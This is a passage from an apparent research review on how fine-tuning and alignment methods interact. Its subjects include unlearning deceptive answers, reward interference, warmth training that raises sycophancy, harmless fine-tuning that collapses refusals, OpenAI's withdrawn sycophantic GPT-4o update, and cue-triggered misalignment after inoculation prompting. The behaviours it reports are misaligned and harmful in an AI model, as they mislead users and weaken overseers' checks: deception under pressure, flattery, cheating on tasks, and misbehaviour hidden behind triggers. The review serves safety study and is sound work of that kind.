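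Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Their scores measure only refusals, so they do not show that the model became malicious or dishonest. The partial recovery should also be read with some caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and found that most of the apparently rapid realignment disappeared when they controlled for response length.

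Deception is a more practical example, because developers want to remove it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that answered questions correctly in a neutral setting but gave false answers when a system prompt pressed them to please the user. One method, counterfactual distillation, trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as in the neutral setting. The table shows the method's side effects on QwQ-32B.

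| Version | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, of 30 | Harmless system instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% |
| PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% |

Counterfactual distillation almost eliminated deception, but the model also learned to ignore its system prompt. It gave away surprises it was supposed to keep secret and followed fewer harmless instructions. Its scores on MMLU and a mathematics benchmark did not drop. PACT, the researchers' own method, trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning before giving the honest answer. It also trains the model on harmless instructions and secrets. NPO has good results in the table, but it left 25% of answers deceptive in the other model.

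None of these methods removed the behaviour permanently. In QwQ-32B treated with PACT, ten training steps on deceptive answers to unfamiliar questions raised the share of answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive from 2.9% to 71.8%, about the level before removal. The same ten examples made the original model deceptive on only 44% of the questions it had previously answered honestly, so they seem to have reactivated an old behaviour more easily than they taught a new one. Harmless training did not bring the deception back; after 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the share with counterfactual distillation was still only 2.2%.

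## Training for one property after another

A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless can train for the two properties together or in turn. In joint training, the developer scores each answer on both properties and trains the model to raise a weighted sum of the scores. In sequential training, the developer trains for one property and then the other, and the second round doesn't reward the first property. Either way, a property can end up worse than if the developer had trained for it alone.

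### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for when joint training raises one of its own rewards. Let $r_m(y)$ be the score of answer $y$ on objective $m$, and let $s = \sum_j \lambda_j r_j$ be the combined score with weights $\lambda_j$. An idealised training step of size $\eta$ shifts probability towards answers with a high combined score:

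$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\eta s(y)}.$$

For a small step, the average of $r_m$ then changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \eta \sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

The covariance compares different answers the model currently gives to the same prompt, and the law averages it over prompts. The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to score well on objective $m$.

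Suppose two rewards have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.2, and the developer gives each a weight of 0.5. The changes per unit of $\eta$ are

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1.2) = -0.1, \qquad 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (-1.2) = 1.4.$$

The first reward falls even though the model is being trained to increase it. The second reward varies more between answers, so it dominates the combined score, and answers that score well on it tend to score worse on the first.

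In this example, either changing the weights or rescaling the rewards would make both rewards rise. If the weights sum to 1, the first reward needs a weight between about 0.55 and 0.77. Rescaling both rewards to a variance of 1 makes their covariance −0.6, so each rises by 0.2 at equal weights. With three or more rewards, rescaling doesn't guarantee that all of them rise, because one reward may have negative covariances with several others.

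The law also applies to the second round of sequential training, where the first reward has a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. The first reward then falls by 1.2, which is 12 times as fast as in joint training.

To first order, the effects of the rewards add up. At a weight of 0.5, the second reward changes the first by −0.6 whether or not the developer also rewards the first, so this change is a side effect rather than an interaction. Interactions can still arise from large steps, or build up over many steps as the model's answers change.

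### Accuracy against clarity and brevity

Lu and Jiang tested nine established methods of combining rewards on nine models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they rewarded correct, clear and concise answers to mathematics problems. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved.

By this definition, 19 of 30 runs on three small models showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same training procedure usually improved all three objectives.

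Accuracy can also fall from its peak when it is the only reward, because reinforcement learning is unstable. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, 5.9 points below its peak. When they weighted all three rewards equally, the model finished at 35.9%, 14.1 points below its peak. Giving accuracy only a third of the total weight may explain some of this difference, but the two versions were only 4 points apart early in training, so most of the gap developed later.

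The covariance law predicted some of the declines but not others. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts, and it fell by 0.04 while the model became better at obeying constraints. But accuracy in mathematics fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. In a summarisation test, coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, even though its covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts.

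Lu and Jiang say these misses occur because the law describes only one update at a time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a series of small steps that each raised accuracy would also raise it overall. The declines probably come from something the idealised step leaves out, such as the way an actual weight update for one prompt also changes the answers to others.

Their remedy, COVER, tracks each reward's covariance with the training update and raises that reward's weight when a running average of the covariance falls below a target. At the highest target tested, it raised final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 35.8% to 43.5% and cut the drop from peak accuracy from 14.9 points to 10.1, but the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The average never reached this target, so COVER raised the weight of accuracy at every step, up to 74% of the total. A fixed schedule of rising weights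 might therefore have worked as well. COVER did not prevent the collapse in the summarisation test.

A developer can also change the data instead of the weights. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues) proposes a criterion that uses reward models to find training samples on which the objectives do not conflict.

### Two rounds of preference training

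Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two objectives, one after the other, in both orders. They scored both objectives after each round, so the study covers all five model versions needed for a complete test of interference.

Their main score is a margin. It measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the original model did, so the original model scores 0. In theory, these margins should add up. The ideal result of DPO multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward implied by the ranked pairs. If the second round starts from the result of the first, then

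$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,e^{r_2(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{(r_1(y)+r_2(y))/\beta},$$

which is the same in either order.

The table compares this prediction with the results. The first two rows use one set of helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the last row uses another.

| Objective scored | Trained alone | Only the other trained | Sum | Trained first | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
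| Harmlessness | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| Helpfulness (second dataset) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Most of the results are close to the sum of the separate effects of each kind of training. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, the helpfulness margin fell from 0.73 to 0.23. Harmlessness training lowered helpfulness by about the same amount in a model that had never had helpfulness training. The drop is therefore almost entirely a side effect of harmlessness training rather than forgetting, and a developer could have predicted it by testing harmlessness training alone.

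Coherence is the main exception. Verbosity training hardly changed coherence in the original model, but when it followed coherence training, it removed about a fifth of the coherence gain, which is interference in the strict sense. On a second score, the percentage of pairs on which the model's preference had improved, coherence fell short of the additive prediction in both orders, so the size of the interaction depends on the scale here too.

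The side effects can be beneficial, as they were with the second helpfulness dataset. Harmlessness training alone raised helpfulness more than helpfulness training did, and helpfulness training afterward raised the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second round. The gradients were nearly perpendicular in every setting, even where scores on the first objective fell, so direct opposition between them is probably not the main cause of the decline. The researchers measured gradients only for the LoRA weights and call this evidence suggestive. All the scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, so they may not reflect what it would write itself.

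### What general preference training changes

Developers often train on general human preferences instead of a named property. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured how this affected properties that the training did not target. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B, ranging from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then applied either DPO or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

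Training improved the models' moral judgment. The share of immoral acts they failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Toxicity hardly changed, but agreement with stereotyped statements rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about a quarter. The models also revealed private information somewhat more often after the user asked them to keep it secret.

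The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, caused most of the increase in bias and the drop in truthfulness, while DPO and PPO caused most of the increase in privacy leaks. A team that scored only the final model could therefore have blamed the wrong stage.

The ethics and bias results may both have come from models learning to say "yes" more often. The ethics test asked whether an act was against human morality, and every act was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. The bias test asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, so "yes" always counted as biased. Saying "yes" more often would therefore improve a model's ethics results and worsen its bias results. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding moral acts to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement was real.

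A flawed measure can also exaggerate a side effect in newer models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules about its character. The share of harmful answers to disguised requests fell from 8.1% to at most 1.4%. In a separate test, the share of answers that a judge model flagged as subtly misaligned rose from 1.0% to between 15.0% and 40.5%, depending on the version of the trained model. For the version with the highest share, 74 of the 81 flagged answers concerned politically sensitive subjects, and the researchers concluded that the judge had been too strict with some of them.

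### Training for warmth

Companies increasingly train chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that this training made models less reliable. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

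The warm models made more errors on all four tests:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Training models to be warm raised their error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were therefore more sycophantic as well as less accurate.

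A general loss of ability does not seem to explain these errors. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks stayed about the same, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below.

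Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth was the cause. They expanded the dataset to 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models on warm rewrites or on the original answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the three models. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

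| Test | Original answers | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical questions | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| MASK | −3.3 | +5.0 |

Training on the original answers did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between long chat conversations and short factual tests.

This does not refute the earlier result. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and their training also harmed abilities unrelated to tone. In one model, training on the original answers lowered the school mathematics score by 27 points. Damage on this scale could hide a smaller effect of warmth. The cold control is also imperfect, because a direct style may itself improve accuracy, which would exaggerate the difference between cold and warm models. Fine-tuning on the original answers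 to the first 1,617 conversations would be a better test than either.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the idea that warmth harms honesty. They built two versions of a smaller training set that resembled the tests. In one, every answer was warm, while in the other, the tone suited the task, such as firm for users with false beliefs. Most abilities survived both kinds of training, but the models trained only on warm answers scored lower on MASK in all three cases, by 15, 29 and 7 points. MASK had only 125 questions, so the smallest gap could be noise, and the firm answers may have raised the other models' scores.

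The effect of warmth training on refusals is also uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused plain harmful requests about as often as the original models did. Their training set included a fixed share of conversations in which the assistant refused, which may have preserved refusals. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report that warmth training made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Both results could be true, because a model that refuses plain requests may still comply with disguised ones. Cheung and Yang suggest training on conversations in which a warm assistant calms a disagreeable user.

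Training directly for sycophancy seems to have narrower effects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models of 20 to 235 billion parameters on sycophantic answers worsened scores on measures of misalignment, including TruthfulQA and a test of harmful requests, by less than 5 points. If this holds more widely, greater sycophancy is unlikely to fully explain the errors of warm models.

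### Losing refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Even training data unrelated to safety can weaken refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the most harmful rating.

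| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The models saw each example only once. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect after five passes over only 100 Alpaca examples. They compared LoRA with training all the weights. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and the MMLU score.

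| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Refusals collapsed in both models when the researchers trained all the weights. Llama also lost 13.6 points on MMLU, so general damage may have contributed to its collapse, but Qwen lost only 4.6. With LoRA, training on 100 examples did not weaken refusals. The method of fine-tuning can therefore matter more than the amount of data, although LoRA did little to preserve Llama's refusals with 5,000 examples.

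Extra safety training beforehand did not stop later fine-tuning from weakening refusals. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on 10,000 refusals, which reduced the success rate of harmful requests to zero. Fine-tuning all the model's weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%.

Some harmless examples may weaken refusals because their gradients happen to oppose safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. With one selection method, harmful requests succeeded against Llama 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Conflicting gradients therefore seem to weaken refusals further, but refusals collapse even without the most conflicting examples.

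Guo and colleagues propose instead that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harm but disrupts the last step, in which recognition leads to a refusal. The best evidence is that a few safety examples restore refusals. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in audio models, which still detected harmful content after fine-tuning but refused it less.

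Their evidence that the fault lies in the final layer is weaker. They copied the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model at the start of its answer, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the next token depends almost entirely on this activation, so copying it would work wherever the fault lay. They also found that the probability of refusing had become far more sensitive to changes in the last layer's weights. The drop in that probability could itself have caused this, because the gradient of an answer's log-probability tends to grow as the answer becomes less likely.

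The subject of the later training may matter too. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on code weakened safety less than fine-tuning on general chat or helpfulness data. The proposed reason is that code has little in common with the conversations used for alignment.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

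OpenAI usually tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

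The covariance law shows how this could happen. In the worked example, the first reward rises by 1 per unit of $\eta$ when it has all the weight, but starts to fall if the developer adds the second reward at equal weight. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a reward based on their ratings could covary negatively with one that discourages sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights or covariances, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

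The account shows that the combined model passed OpenAI's checks. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and released the model anyway.

It is unclear whether the changes interacted. The launch process did not measure sycophancy, so a change that "looked beneficial" could have made the model more sycophantic by itself. The ratings reward might have caused most of the problem alone, several small side effects might have added up, or the changes might have been harmful only together. OpenAI says that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, notes that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side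 effects.

To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would need to publish sycophancy scores for the previous model, for versions with each change alone, and for the combined model. After the withdrawal, the company said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release.

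## Combinations that hold up, and failures that standard tests miss

Some interventions combine with little loss, as RMU and knowledge editing did in tests by Kolbeinsson and colleagues. Among alignment interventions, the clearest example is inoculation prompting on top of alignment pretraining. But a combination can pass standard tests because the unwanted behaviour now appears only under certain prompts that those tests leave out.

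### Inoculation prompting after alignment pretraining

Inoculation prompting is for training data that teach something useful along with something harmful. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the harmful trait, then later runs the model without it. *Inoculation Prompting* gives the example of a model trained on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in four settings that the method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the desired skills, though it sometimes made models comply with more harmful requests.

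The method probably works because the prompt leaves the model with less to learn. Fine-tuning pushes up a token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a prompt asking for bad advice raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.8, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

Alignment pretraining acts much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. A gap remained after both models received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO (9% against 34%, with a system prompt asking for helpful,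 honest and harmless behaviour). However, alignment pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

There is reason to expect interference, because a model that has read about well-behaved AI systems may resist a prompt that asks for bad behaviour. If it does, $p$ stays low and the harmful data change the model more. A researcher working on the combination made a similar prediction in the post *inoculation prompting open questions and my research*.

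*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found no interference between the two interventions. The study applied inoculation to two alignment-pretrained models and one unfiltered model, all with 6.9 billion parameters. Without inoculation, 6.6–7.3% of answers showed emergent misalignment. A strongly worded inoculation prompt reduced this to 0.2–0.3% in all three models. In an equivalence test, inoculation's effect on the alignment-pretrained models was within 3 percentage points of its effect on the unfiltered model at each of three prompt strengths.

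A margin of 3 points is loose when the whole effect is about 7 points, because an interaction that cancelled two-fifths of inoculation's benefit would still fall within it. The separate rates are more convincing, because strong inoculation removed at least about 95% of the misalignment in every model, and no confidence interval for the remaining misalignment rate went above 0.7%.

This pair was also a fairly easy case. All three models started with nearly the same rate of emergent misalignment, so alignment pretraining had no visible effect on the property the study measured. The result shows that alignment pretraining did not weaken inoculation, but it does not show what happens when two interventions reduce the same misbehaviour. If alignment pretraining had already lowered the rate to 1%, inoculation could have removed at most one more percentage point, and a 3-point margin would have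 been meaningless.

The equivalence test also covers only one direction. Inoculation trains a model on harmful answers to prompts that request them, which could undo some of what alignment pretraining achieved. Checking this would require scoring the two-option questions before and after inoculated fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues did not test whether the benefits of alignment pretraining extend to frontier models or survive the training that teaches models to reason.

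### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Standard tests for emergent misalignment use general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked what happens when the questions resemble the harmful training data. Working mainly with the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, they tested three common remedies: mixing the harmful data with benign data, training on benign data afterwards, and adding a prompt that makes the harmful behaviour acceptable.

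The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on code with undisclosed security flaws. The coding cue is a system prompt that asks for the answer as a Python string.

| Model and remedy | Without cue | Cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code and 80% benign chat | below 0.4 | Coding | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1 | Coding | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, then 10,000 benign conversations | near 0 | Coding | 0.41 |
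| GPT-4.1, flawed code requested for teaching | near 0 | Teaching | 7.1 |

Some of these remedies worked fairly well even with the cue. In earlier experiments, GPT-4o trained only on flawed code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on standard questions and 65% of the time in a coding context. The rate of 0.41% after 10,000 benign conversations is far lower.

The remedies reduce misalignment much more on standard questions than on questions with a cue. The coding context roughly tripled the misalignment rate in the untreated model, but the cue raised it more than fiftyfold in the GPT-4o model trained on the mixture. A low score on standard questions is therefore much weaker evidence of safety after treatment than before it.

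The cues can be ordinary. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The training did not change its accuracy on TruthfulQA.

Inoculation can leave even stranger triggers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculating system prompt that asked it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When asked its name in the format used for those facts, a model trained without this prompt answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models gave that answer no more than 1% of the time without a system prompt, but nearly always with the training prompt. Even an instruction never to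 adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back in some models. A differently worded inoculation prompt left only triggers that closely resembled it, so the results depend heavily on wording.

Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. The first was to train a model on its own false answers instead of another model's. GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Using a model's own answers did not work for every model. The second change was to add written reasoning to the training data, which lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning itself may explain little of that drop, because the rate also fell, to 6.3%, when the researchers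 generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning.

The same pattern occurs in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Later safety training removed the resulting misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

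A prompt's wording is only a rough guide to whether it will act as a trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared wording with the model's internal state. They inoculated 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, then tested them with many system prompts. For each prompt, they calculated the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token before the answer and the average activation on the inoculated training examples.

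This similarity predicted which prompts would bring emergent misalignment back, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity in meaning between the prompts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, with answers in capital letters, the internal measure had correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity in meaning had a weak negative correlation.

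A team with access to the weights could use this measure to choose which prompts to test first. The correlation does not show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return. Part of it may be unrelated to inoculation, because a prompt such as "You give bad advice" resembles the training context and would make many untrained models misbehave too.

For the same reason, a high misalignment rate with the training prompt restored can be misleading. Kwon and colleagues raised the inoculated 7B model's rate from 1.2% to 48.1% by describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. But in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah found that three other open models averaged about 60% under that description before any harmful training. To measure what the harmful data added, researchers have to run the same prompt on the model from before fine-tuning.

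*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some protection remained with the inoculation prompt present, which would not be expected if inoculation only attached the behaviour to the prompt. It also reports that prompts asking for the harmful trait worked better than placebo prompts. Both results fit the idea that a suitable prompt leaves the model with less to learn. The Hitler experiment may fit too, because a request for "an unexpected character" gives a model little reason to choose Hitler. The training therefore still had to teach the persona, and the model could learn to associate it with the prompt.

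Attaching behaviour to a prompt can also hide traits the developer wants. According to *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, training with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can keep learned traits from appearing when the prompt is absent. Varying the prompt's wording during training brought the wanted traits back but weakened the suppression of the unwanted one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* proposes leaving the prompt off examples that contain only the wanted trait. The researchers repeated these examples, which made up 5% of the data, until they filled 25% of the training positions. On average across five setups, this reduced leakage of the unwanted trait to about the level of models trained only on clean examples.

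### Repairing inoculation with consistency training

A second intervention can also remove the trigger that inoculation created. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this in four steps on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

1. Fine-tune the model on harmful advice with an inoculation prompt.
2. Remove the prompt and sample 200 of the model's answers, which are now nearly all harmless.
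3. Put the inoculation prompt back in front of the same questions, but keep the harmless answers as the targets.
4. Fine-tune the inoculated model on these pairs once.

After inoculation alone, the models trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9–40.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. After consistency training, the rate was close to zero in all three models, with or without the prompt. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead achieved only part of this reduction, so additional training alone does not explain it.

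The repair also worked with wording that the models had not seen. The researchers tried 17 system prompts, including general prompts, paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and personas that hinted at the trait. Under the paraphrases and personas, the sports models gave misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. Under every prompt except the "malicious, evil assistant" one, the rate was at most 4% for the models trained on medical advice and 2% for those trained on financial advice. Gautam and Shah report rates of about 11–17% under that prompt, well below the 60% average for the original models.

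That last result looks good, but it could mean that the models now follow system prompts less in general. A reader of Gautam and Shah's post raised this concern and was told in reply that the models might indeed ignore instructions to give harmful advice. Counterfactual distillation, which works in a similar way, had this side effect on QwQ-32B. The inoculated models need the same tests with secrets and harmless instructions before anyone can say that the repair avoids it.

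Consistency training for other purposes has had mixed side effects. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. They then gave it biographical facts about dangerous people, which can draw a model into imitating them, and scored its answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. The training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. The effect on refusals is unclear, because 0.87 is listed in one table as the rate of successful attacks after this training and in another as the refusal rate. Combining different consistency methods, either at the same time or in sequence, did not help.

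Another possible repair is to mix examples of self-report into the training data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that adding such examples to inoculated training of GPT-4.1 made misalignment spread less to related prompts.

### Inoculation during midtraining

An ordinary phrase such as "evil assistant" has associations that a developer cannot control. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by inventing a new token and teaching the model its meaning before training it on harmful data. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with a system prompt that placed it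 in this mode, and tested it without the token.

The table shows results for a 120-billion-parameter model. Narrow misalignment means giving risky advice, and broad misalignment is an average over six other tests. None of the system prompts contained the new token.

| Version and test prompt | Narrow (%) | Broad (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, ordinary prompt | 49 | 41 |
| Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 21 | 17 |
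| Midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 38 | 27 |
| Midtraining, "simulation mode" | 43 | 33 |
| Midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 51 | 37 |

The new token did not stop related words from triggering misalignment. The ordinary word "quarantine" brought back nearly all the misalignment that midtraining had prevented. Prompts containing it caused almost no misalignment before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the model was not simply following a request for bad behaviour.

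O'Brien and colleagues compared the midtraining method with ordinary inoculation prompting but did not combine the two, so the experiment tests it as a replacement, not an addition. Midtraining did not do better overall, since inoculation prompting produced less narrow misalignment and about the same broad misalignment. In one reinforcement learning test, however, midtraining was more reliable, keeping misalignment low in every run while inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

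Much of the benefit seems to come from merely having a separate mode. Documents about harmless quirks, such as relating everything to baking when in quarantine mode, lowered broad misalignment by an average of 13 points, compared with 20 points for documents about unsafe behaviour. The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and hardly reduced narrow misalignment in a 550-billion-parameter one. More documents did not always help, as misalignment rose again with 1.8 billion tokens instead of 300 million.

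### Filtering data and adding later safeguards

Filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data can prevent a model from learning from it. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from one model's pretraining data, which lowered its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data lowered the rate to 9%, and doing both gave about the same result as adding the documents alone. This does not show that the two interventions interfere, because their separate reductions of 14 and 36 points add up to 50, and the rate could fall by at most 45.

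Filtering could make later safety training less effective, though. When Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI systems instead, misaligned choices rose to 51%. But after the same safety training, this model behaved better than the one without the added documents. They suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily if the model has already been exposed to it. Each model was pretrained only once, so chance differences between runs could also contribute to this result.

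The case for combining filtering with other safeguards is stronger for hazardous knowledge. The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without proxies for biohazardous knowledge resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of such text. But these models can still use hazardous information if a search tool supplies it. Refusal training or a filter on search results could cover that gap. Refusal training alone gives little protection once someone can download and fine-tune the model, and data filtering helps most in that case.

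### Telling suppression from removal

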